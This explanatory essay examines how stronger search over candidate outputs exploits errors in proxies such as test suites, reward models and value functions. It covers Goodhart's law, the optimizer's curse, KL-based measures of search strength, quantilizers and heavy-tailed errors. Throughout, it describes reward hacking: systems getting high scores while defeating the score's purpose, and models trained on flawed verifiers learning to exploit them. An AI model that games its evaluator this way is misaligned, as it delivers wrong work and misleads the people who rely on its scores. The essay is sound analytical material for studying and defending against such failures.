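# How stronger search exploits errors in a proxy and finds strategies nobody foresaw

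## Proxies, evaluators and search

Many AI systems generate several candidate answers, score each one and keep the one with the highest score. Engineers use this method, called search, to write programs, prove theorems, choose moves in games and plan the movements of robots. The score nearly always stands in for something that is hard to measure directly, such as whether a program would work on every possible input. A longer search can find a better answer, but it can also find one whose score is too high.

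In one competitive programming problem, a program receives a row of numbers and must earn the largest possible total by removing pairs of neighboring numbers. Each removal earns the difference between the two numbers, and the gap then closes. Suppose a language model writes 64 programs for this problem and a developer keeps whichever passes the most tests. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two candidates that passed the whole test suite but gave different answers on a new input (98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96). One returned 159 and the other 167. Removing 98 and 77 earns 21 points, then 86 and 25 earn 61, then 2 and 79, which are neighbors by now, earn 77, for a total of 159. No legal order of removals earns more. The program that returned 167 had solved a looser version of the problem, in which the rule about neighbors did not fully apply,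 and none of the tests exposed the error.

The *true objective* is what the developer wants, which here is a program that gives the right total for every valid input. The *proxy* is the measurable score used in its place, here the number of tests passed. The *evaluator* is whatever computes the proxy, in this case the test suite. The *search* is drawing 64 programs and keeping one. The faulty program is an *overestimate* because its proxy score is higher than its true value warrants.

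Such a search succeeds only if at least one candidate is correct and the evaluator then picks a correct one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as the product of these two probabilities, which behave very differently as the number of candidates grows. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, a small language model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems given enough attempts, but choosing the most common answer among those attempts was right only about 43% of the time.

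### Kinds of evaluator

A *test suite* runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It treats the program as a black box, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out, so it can pass wrong programs and reject right ones. Wrong programs pass mainly because the suite leaves out inputs on which they would fail. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes an early system that sampled very many programs, reports that two existing benchmarks commonly marked incorrect programs as correct for this reason. Adding tests helps only if the new tests separate right programs from wrong ones. When Ma and colleagues chose among programs by how much their outputs agreed, 16 inputs from the official tests worked much better than 64 random inputs on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad.

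People also make mistakes when they write tests. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in a benchmark for coding agents. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. Most of the defects denied credit for good work, but two accepted bad work. One of these was a pass mark of nine-tenths, which gave full marks for 12 correct circuit designs out of 13, so a circuit with a proven counterexample passed.

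A test suite is a *verifier*, an evaluator that accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish this from ranking, where the evaluator compares candidates and picks the best, though they concede that the boundary can be unclear. The most reliable verifiers are proof checkers. If the checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid, but the checker cannot detect whether the theorem someone typed in is the one they meant. Unit tests and language models that act as judges do accept wrong answers. This matters more than rejecting good ones, because the system can draw another candidate after a false rejection, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. Drawing more candidates does not make false acceptances rarer. Adding judges may not help much, because their errors coincide.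 In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark got past at least six of eight language-model judges.

For an essay or a piece of advice there is no test to run. Developers then train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people, or another judge, would rate an output. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The network gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the formula

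P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

fits the recorded choices. If A leads by one point, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time; if it leads by two, about 88%. Only the differences carry information. Adding ten points to every answer would leave all the predictions as they were.

Some of a reward model's errors come from its human annotators, who disagree with each other and make mistakes. Others come from limited data, since a search can reach outputs unlike any the annotators compared. Liu and colleagues give repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as examples that score well with reward models and badly with humans. A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examines models that write a critique before they choose between two answers. Gemini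 2.5 Pro paired a correct choice with a flawed critique 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%, and a smaller specialized model 44%. These figures are rough, because Gemini 2.5 Pro itself compared the critiques with human ones, but they suggest that accuracy on past comparisons is weak evidence of how a reward model will treat a new kind of answer.

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, either in addition to the final answer or instead of it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that its training labels may come from sampling. Another model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight reach it, the label is 0.75. The label measures how often the second model reaches the answer from that step, so it can be wrong about whether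 the step is valid. A false step gets a high label if the model usually corrects it later, and a valid step gets a low label if it begins an argument the model can't complete. Checking only the final answer gives much less feedback, but *VeriGate* (2026) describes such checks as reliable and hard to exploit when the verifier is trustworthy. A process reward model may be biased or badly calibrated because it is learned.

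A *value function* estimates how well things will go from a given position or state. A chess program cannot play every line to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and uses the value function to score the position it has reached. (The sampled label for a reasoning step is also a value estimate of a half-finished solution.) The estimates are least reliable for positions that rarely came up in training. Training often uses the function's own estimates of later positions as targets, so an error about one position can spread to the earlier positions that lead to it.

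The last kind, a *world model*, predicts what follows from an action. It becomes part of an evaluator when a planner uses it to predict the result of a plan and then scores that predicted result. Its errors tend to build up because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. *Model exploitation* happens when a planner chooses a plan because the world model wrongly predicts success. Hand-built simulators have the same weakness. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a controller for a communication network may come to depend on unrealistic features of the simulated radio channels, queues or user movement.

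### Four search procedures

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest score. It requires no further training and works with almost any model. The evaluator scores only finished outputs.

*Beam search* builds solutions step by step and keeps only a few partial solutions at each step. With a beam of four, the system extends each of four partial solutions in several ways, scores all the extensions, keeps the four highest-scoring ones and repeats until the solutions are complete. The evaluator has to score unfinished work, and the search permanently discards a good solution if its early steps score too low.

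*Tree search* also goes step by step, but it can return to a branch it left earlier. In a typical round, the system follows promising or little-explored branches from the starting point, adds a step, estimates how good the result is, and adds that estimate to the record of every step on the path. After many rounds, it commits to the first step with the best record.

*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of complete candidates. It alters or combines the better ones, scores the offspring, drops the lowest scorers and repeats, often for many generations. Because each generation builds on earlier winners, the search can end up far from where it started. A candidate that the proxy overrates can survive a round and produce many more overrated candidates.

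### Searching and training

All four procedures leave the underlying model unchanged, so a best-of-n search has to be repeated each time the same prompt comes up. Training changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely on the first draw, including for prompts that never came up in training. The same reward model can be used to filter finished outputs or as the target of training.

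An evaluator's errors have different consequences in best-of-n sampling and in training. Best-of-n can only return an answer that the model would sometimes have written anyway, and an overestimate does harm only in the answer it causes to be selected. Training on the same overestimate can make previously rare outputs common, and the reward model may never have learned to judge outputs of that kind. Stroebl and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained on feedback from an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a trained system also does not fully satisfy its training objective, which is itself at best a proxy for what people wanted.

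Developers often combine search and training. In rejection sampling, they draw many solutions, keep those that a verifier accepts and train a model on them, so any wrong solutions the verifier accepts go into the training data. Ma and colleagues built their own system partly this way. They sampled attempts from a larger model, kept about 60,000 successful ones and trained a smaller model to imitate them.

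### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The best-known warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). He was referring to monetary measures that broke down after central banks targeted them. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits that wording to Strathern (1997), whose paper *'Improving ratings'* is about the auditing of British universities.

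The popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. Programmers select code by its test results every day, and on the whole they get better code. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often the proxy and goal differ by a very large amount. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case in which the proxy stays informative under any amount of optimization and the goal rises to its maximum. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which more search raises the proxy score and lowers true value. Tests with a weak search may not reveal that this stage is coming. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that the proxy may break down only once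 optimization is strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score while defeating the score's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score itself is flawed. For instance, a network controller might improve average delay while users at the edge of the network get almost no service. In the second, the score is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as a glitch that lets a game character skip the level. The usual remedy is to change the score in the first case and repair the environment in the second. Neither kind requires the system to intend it. Not every overestimate is a hack, and the program that returned 167 may just have had a bug that the tests missed.

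### Three outcomes

When a stronger search finds an option with a higher score, the option may be an improvement that people expected, an improvement that nobody expected, or no improvement at all. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, found both kinds of improvement. It rediscovered corner openings that human players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for openings of its own, which professionals now study.

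The score rises in all three cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. A developer who compared the two programs by their reported totals would take 167 for an improvement on 159, perhaps even a discovery. Exposing the mistake requires a check outside the evaluator, in this case comparing each removal with the rule about neighbors. Surprise is also an unreliable sign of a mistake. Dharna and colleagues recount that Go players who saw one of AlphaGo's most celebrated moves suspected an error by the human operator. The outcomes can also overlap, since an option can be better than every alternative and still be worse than its score indicated.

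## How to measure the strength of a search

*Search strength* is how far a search moves the chosen option away from what the system would have produced without selection. The simplest measure is n, the number of candidates, which is easy to count and roughly tracks the compute used. But searches with the same n can differ greatly in strength. If someone asks a language model for the capital of France, nearly all of its answers will be the same, so the best of 1,000 is hardly different from the first. The best-scoring of 1,000 essays, however, may be one that the model would almost never write. The count also ignores how the search uses its candidates, since forty options might be forty finished answers or four choices at each of ten steps.

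### KL divergence

Without selection, a model produces each possible output y with some probability p(y). Selection changes these probabilities to new ones, s(y). The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the change as

KL = the average of log(s(y) / p(y)), taken over the outputs that the search returns.

KL is measured here with the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. It is zero if selection changes nothing. If a model outputs yes or no with equal probability and selection always returns yes, the probability of yes doubles and KL is log 2, about 0.69 nats.

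Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation replaces each output's score with its rank v, the fraction of the model's outputs that score lower. Without selection, v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below v only if all n draws do, which has probability v^n. The derivative, n·v^(n−1), is the factor by which selection changes the probability of outputs at rank v. KL is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log v over the selected outputs. The average of log v over these outputs is −1/n, so KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

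For n = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats. The largest n in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was 60,000, which is only about 10 nats.

The formula is exact if no two draws ever have the same score, but scores must match when the model produces the same output twice. Many papers treated the formula as exact for language models anyway, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In the yes-or-no example, the true KL never exceeds 0.69 for any n, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that different outputs always have different scores. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic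 Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reached similar bounds without that assumption, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

The error is small when repeats are rare. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long answers, where each exact text might have a probability below one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. The error can be larger for short answers, which are more likely to repeat. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, for the capital of France, the formula gave a value well above their better estimate even at about n = 20.

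### The largest factor

KL is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare output becomes much more likely. Suppose selection raises the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to one in a hundred, while making everything else slightly less likely. The harmful output is now 10,000 times as likely, yet KL is only about 0.08 nats. Best-of-2 has a higher KL, 0.19 nats, but can at most double the probability of any output.

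A third measure is the largest factor by which selection can raise any outcome's probability. For best-of-n this factor is at most n, because the search can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produced it. If each draw produces the output with probability p, the chance that at least one does is at most the sum of the n probabilities, np. The same bound holds for a class of outputs if p is the probability of the class.

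If a harmful output has a probability of one in a million, best-of-1,000 can therefore raise that probability to at most one in a thousand. The exact chance that the output appears among the 1,000 draws is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000, just under 0.001. This limit holds even if the evaluator always gives the harmful output the top score. At n = 1,000,000, however, the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

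Best-of-n multiplies the probability of most outputs by far less than the full factor of n. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that it returns a particular output as b^n − a^n, where b is the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than that output and a is the share that score strictly lower. The output's original probability was b − a, so selection multiplies it by at most n·b^(n−1). In best-of-16, an output in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times rarer, and only outputs in roughly the top 17% become more likely. A harmful output approaches the factor of 16 only if the evaluator ranks it near the top.

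KL and the largest factor both belong to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to the largest changes in probability. Mroueh gives a best-of-n bound for the whole family. For KL, the bound is the formula above. As the weight on large changes increases, the bound rises toward log n, the logarithm of the largest factor. For n = 16, it rises from 1.8 nats for KL toward 2.8 nats.

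### Choosing at every step

The bound becomes much weaker when a search selects at each step of a solution. The probability of a complete solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Choosing among n options can multiply the probability of one step by at most n, so choosing at each of T steps can multiply the probability of the complete solution by at most n^T. With four options at each of ten steps, this limit is 4^10, or about a million. The system generates only 40 options in all, and choosing among 40 complete answers could multiply the probability by at most 40.

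A real search may not reach that ceiling. Suppose a harmful solution takes ten particular steps, each with a probability of one in four, and the evaluator scores the harmful step highest whenever it appears. Without selection, the model would produce this solution about once in a million attempts. With four draws per step, the harmful step appears among them 68% of the time, and it appears at all ten steps about 2.2% of the time. Selection therefore makes the solution about 23,000 times as likely. Best-of-40 over complete answers would raise its probability to at most one in 26,000.

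KL grows more slowly than the largest factor by which a search can multiply an answer's probability. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL of stepwise selection is at most the best-of-n formula times the average number of steps. Choosing among four options at each of ten steps therefore gives a KL of at most 6.4 nats, though the largest factor is about a million. Best-of-1,600 over complete answers has about the same KL, but its largest factor is only 1,600.

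### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based a proposal for safer search on the largest factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her *quantilizer*, which starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and draws one action at random from that fraction. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks toward zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that the person might conceivably take.

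Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, that the proxy leaves out. An action with probability p(a) in the trusted distribution has a probability of at most p(a)/q after selection, because the quantilizer drops some actions and scales up the rest by 1/q. The expected cost is the sum of each action's new probability times its cost, so

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ sum of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

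A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of a trusted distribution has at most ten times the expected harm of sampling from the whole distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most a hundred times.

The random draw limits the damage. Suppose one action in the trusted distribution has a probability of one in a million and a hidden cost of $1 million, while the others cost nothing. An action drawn from that distribution then costs $1 on average. If the expensive action also has the highest proxy score, a system that maximizes the proxy will pay $1 million every time. A top-1% quantilizer will choose that action with a probability of at most one in 10,000, so its average cost will be at most $100. Carey's essay *When to use quantilization* also recounts Taylor's proof that no other strategy with the same limit on how much it can multiply any action's probability can achieve a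 higher expected proxy score.

Best-of-n sampling from a trusted distribution has a similar guarantee, since its factor-n bound limits the expected hidden cost to n times its value under that distribution. A system can sample from a quantilizer by drawing until an output passes a score threshold that only the top fraction q meets. This takes 1/q draws on average, and Beirami and colleagues show that it has a KL of log(1/q).

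A quantilizer's main weakness is that it is only as safe as its trusted distribution. If one in a hundred of the trusted actions is disastrous, a top-1% quantilizer could choose a disaster every time without breaking the bound. In practice, the distribution is likely to be a model trained on human behavior, and any harmful actions the model adds by mistake increase the risk. A narrow distribution can also exclude good actions, because a quantilizer never chooses an action that has zero probability in the distribution.

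MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If each decision has a separate guarantee, the overall guarantee weakens with each decision, as it does in stepwise selection. Ten decisions with q = 1/4 allow a combined factor of about a million. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

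*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on how the proxy can be wrong. The guarantee holds when hidden effects can be very bad but only good up to some limit. If there is no limit on how good they can be, the trusted distribution may be safe on average only because a few very beneficial actions offset harmful ones, and a quantilizer may drop the beneficial ones. In that case, plain imitation of the trusted distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

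Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward when the true objective was to stay up and travel. On all three tasks, quantilizers that imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations did better on the true objective than systems trained to maximize the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, a top-1% quantilizer did clearly better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The experiments were small, and the quantilizers had little data to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

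### Comparing different kinds of search

The measures can put the same searches in different orders, as these calculations show (assuming no ties):

| Search | Options drawn | KL (nats) | Largest possible factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 16 answers | 16 | 1.8 | 16 |
| Random draw from the top sixteenth | 16 on average | 2.8 | 16 |
| Best of 40 answers | 40 | 2.7 | 40 |
| Best of 4 options at each of 10 steps | 40 | at most 6.4 | about 1,000,000 |
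| Best of 1,000 answers | 1,000 | 5.9 | 1,000 |

None of these figures depends on the quality of the evaluator. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats whether the evaluator is perfect or scores every output at random. How far the search exploits the evaluator depends on whether the evaluator overestimates the top-ranked outputs.

The same KL can therefore accompany very different amounts of exploitation, especially across methods. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, a form of training that gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL, both to improve the true reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, whereas each training update starts from a model that earlier updates have already changed. Some of those changes may be unrelated to the score. For example, a model that switches from American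 to British spelling moves away from its original distribution even if neither the proxy nor the true objective changes. A small, well-aimed change can instead affect the score a lot while adding little KL, like the 10,000-fold increase that added 0.08 nats. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is useful for comparing different strengths of one method, where it gave smooth curves of true reward, but not for comparing methods.

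Researchers still often compare methods at equal KL. Beirami and colleagues give the usual reason, that a model with a low KL keeps most of the original model's abilities. KL is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't measure how much the search has exploited the evaluator.

Evolutionary search fits all three measures poorly because the winners of each round change what the next round can produce, so there is no fixed distribution to start from. A researcher could define the unselected distribution as the result of the same process with survivors chosen at random, but finding the probability of a particular program would then mean summing over every line of descent that could lead to it, which is impractical for any sizable search. The largest-factor bound is easy to compute but too large to be useful. Choosing one parent from 100 offspring in each of 50 generations allows a factor of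 100^50, or 1 followed by 100 zeros. The number of candidates, 5,000 in this case, still measures how much computation the search used. But the candidates in the last generation descend from 49 successive winners, so the search may have gone much further than 5,000 independent draws from the original model would.

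## Why the top-scoring option is overrated, and when it is also worse

Suppose a company must choose among three equally good projects. Its estimates of their value are unbiased, meaning each would be right on average if the company repeated the analysis many times. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. Since the projects are equally good, that estimate is highest only because its error was the most favorable, so the project will probably disappoint. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest one is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

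If the three errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate rises to 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) contains a short proof that the curse doesn't depend on the projects being equal or the errors being normal. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher, so W's overestimate (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so W's averages zero or more.

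Real differences between the options weaken the curse. If the true values of three projects are one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best project 73% of the time, and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time, and the overestimate falls to 0.07. (*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error that had made the overestimates in the original paper much too small, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54.) Shared errors also weaken the curse. An oil company that uses one estimate of the reserves to value every plan for a field may overvalue all the plans, but that error doesn't favor one plan over another.

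Best-of-n sampling makes the same kind of choice with far more options. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

### How fast the overestimate grows

For large x, the probability that a standard normal error (one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) exceeds x is about

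e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)).

Among n errors, the expected number above x is n times this probability. The highest error usually lies near the x at which the expected number is 1. Setting it to 1 and taking logarithms gives

x²/2 + log(x√(2π)) = log n.

The second term grows much more slowly than the first. Dropping it leaves x ≈ √(2 log n), or σ√(2 log n) if the errors have standard deviation σ.

The approximation is somewhat high, giving 3.0 for n = 100 and 4.3 for n = 10,000, where the exact averages are 2.5 and 3.9. But it correctly predicts that the largest error grows slowly, by only about 1.3 standard deviations when going from 100 to 10,000 candidates.

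### Overrated but still better

In practice, options differ in true value as well as in error. Suppose that

proxy = true value + error,

where the true value and the error are independent standard normals. The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, so the highest of 100 scores averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. The true value and the error have the same distribution, so each accounts on average for half of any given score. The winner is therefore worth about 1.8 and overrated by about 1.8. At n = 10,000, it scores about 5.4, is worth about 2.7 and is overrated by about 2.7. The overestimate has grown by half, yet the longer search has also found an option that is almost a full point better.

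A noisier evaluator slows the improvement without stopping it. With normal true values and errors, both centered on zero, the true value accounts on average for this share of any score:

(variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error).

If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the share is one-tenth. The winner then scores 7.9 at n = 100 and is worth 0.8. At n = 10,000 it scores 12.2 and is worth 1.2.

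The same formula can correct for the disappointment. Multiplying each score by the share gives an estimate that is right on average, even for the winner. This is a simple case of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend. If every score is equally reliable, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking, so the company chooses the same project but expects less of it. The ranking can change when reliability varies. An option that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an adjusted value of 1.5, while one that scores 4 with an error variance of 4 has an adjusted value of only 0.8. Ben-Haim points out that the adjustment is difficult in practice because someone has to supply the probability distributions.

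### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result above depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Errors that exceed x with probability 1/x³ are heavy-tailed, while normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

An option can score 20 with a true value of 10 and an error of 10, or with an ordinary true value and an error of 20. If true value and error both follow standard normal distributions, the even split is more likely by a factor of e^100, so a very high score is good evidence of high value. But if the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an error above 10 is only eight times as likely as one above 20. A true value of 10 is still almost impossible, so nearly every option that scores 20 will have an ordinary true value and a huge error.

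Suppose true values are still standard normal and errors exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. About one option in a thousand scores above 10, and these have an average true value of about 0.3. About one in a million scores above 100, and their average true value is about 0.03. With normal errors, the top thousandth of options have an average true value of about 2.4, and the top millionth about 3.5.

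Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version about the average true value of all options that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, this average approaches the average across all options if the errors are independent of true value and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above), and large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors. If the errors are independent and their tail falls faster than any exponential, the average rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly find that when true value and error both have power-law tails and the error's tail is thicker, higher scores go with lower true value among the top scorers.

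Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard in training. Developers often penalize a model's KL divergence from its original version, hoping that a model which stays close to the original can't do much to exploit the reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while keeping its KL arbitrarily close to zero. In the 1/x³ example, errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL of only about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, with a KL of about 0.0003 nats. Best-of-n can't do this when n is modest, because of the factor-n bound.

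Tests of a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, suggest that its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used it to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched directly for strings with very high scores. A chat model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. However, there are more than 10^2000 possible strings, so no search can rule out a string with an extreme score.

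A developer could also cap the score, which removes the heavy tail. That works badly if true value is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, where capping the reward would remove the incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value should keep rising with more optimization, but Gao and colleagues measured a fall when they optimized against reward models. Of the explanations Kwa and colleagues offer, the most likely is that errors depend on true value, so whatever inflates an answer's score also tends to make the answer worse.

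### Errors that are worse for some options

In the example with two standard normals, every option had the same chance of a given error. Now suppose that one option in 1,000 triggers a bug in the evaluator, which gives it a score of 12 although it is worth 0. A search over 100 candidates includes a buggy option about 10% of the time, which lowers the winner's average value from 1.8 to 1.6. A search over 1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and the average falls to 0.8. At n = 10,000 a buggy option almost always wins, and the average is close to zero. As n grows, the winner's average true value rises and then falls, even though no score is extreme enough to count as a heavy tail. A developer who tried the evaluator on 20 candidates would have only a 2% chance of seeing the problem.

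Unbiased errors can do similar damage if they are larger for some options than others. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values are standard normal and the proxy is exact except for middling options, those with true values between −1 and 1. For these, the error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An option can score above 10 if its true value is above 10, which has a probability of about 10^−23, or if it is middling and has an error of at least 9, which is rare but vastly more likely. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore middling. As the threshold rises, their average true value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because middling options with true values near 1 need a smaller error to pass. Either way, the average gain is at most 1, although some options are worth far more.

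### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects separates four ways in which selecting on a proxy can go wrong.

*Regressional Goodhart* arises because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The category includes both the example with two standard normals, where the overestimate is harmless, and the case of independent heavy-tailed errors, where the search gains nothing.

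*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when the search reaches options for which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. It covers both a buggy evaluator and a proxy whose errors are random noise only for middling options. *Embedded Agency* calls it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the relationship can change suddenly.

In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. For instance, informative answers may be both longer and better. Gao and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn to favor length for that reason. If it does, the search will select longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments.

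*Adversarial Goodhart* requires someone or something that tries to game the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could. A fixed model does not adapt to the evaluator while independent candidates are drawn from it, so adversarial Goodhart arises only if the model already learned in training to produce answers that exploit the evaluator.

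The categories describe causes, but predicting how far a search can go before true value falls also requires knowing how scores are distributed among good and bad options.

### Correct answers against incorrect ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds on these problems exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one. If a model is right with probability p and n is large, the first is the top scorer among about np answers and the second is the top scorer among about n(1 − p).

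Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest score among n answers from one group is roughly that group's mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 log n). When n is small, the means matter most. As n grows, the standard deviations matter more, and the group with the larger one eventually has the higher top score, however low its mean.

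The change from n = 1 to n = 2 depends on one comparison. A second draw matters only if one answer is right and the other wrong, so accuracy improves if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. For normal scores, this means μc > μw. Combining the early trend with the eventual one gives four phases:

| Mean scores | Spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
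| Correct answers higher | Correct answers equal or wider | Rises toward 100% |
| Correct answers lower | Correct answers wider | Falls, then rises toward 100% |
| Correct answers higher | Incorrect answers wider | Rises, then falls toward 0% |
| Correct answers lower | Incorrect answers equal or wider | Falls toward 0% |

The condition for a rise followed by a fall is therefore μc > μw and σw > σc. Yano and colleagues call this phase reward hacking, but it occurs with any evaluator that scores right answers higher on average and scores wrong answers less consistently than right ones.

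Setting the two approximate top scores equal gives the point at which incorrect answers catch up:

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n)

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, the crossover n* is e² (about 7). Halving the difference in spread to 0.25 raises n* about 400-fold, to e⁸ (about 3,000). A developer can't expect to locate the crossover from a small sample, because a slight error in either spread changes the estimate greatly.

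Yano and colleagues call n* a rough crossover, not the exact number of candidates that maximizes accuracy. The two can be far apart. Suppose half of all answers are correct, μc = 1, μw = 0 and σc = 1. If σw = 1.5, accuracy rises from 50% for a single draw to about 65% near n = 7, as the formula suggests, then drops to about 21% at n = 1,000. If σw = 1.25, accuracy peaks at about 74% near n = 30 and has already fallen to about 64% by n = 3,000, where the formula puts the crossover. Accuracy falls because the highest scores are not the best evidence of correctness. In the second case, an answer that scores 2.8 has a 75% chance of being correct, while an answer that scores 5 has only a 56% chance.

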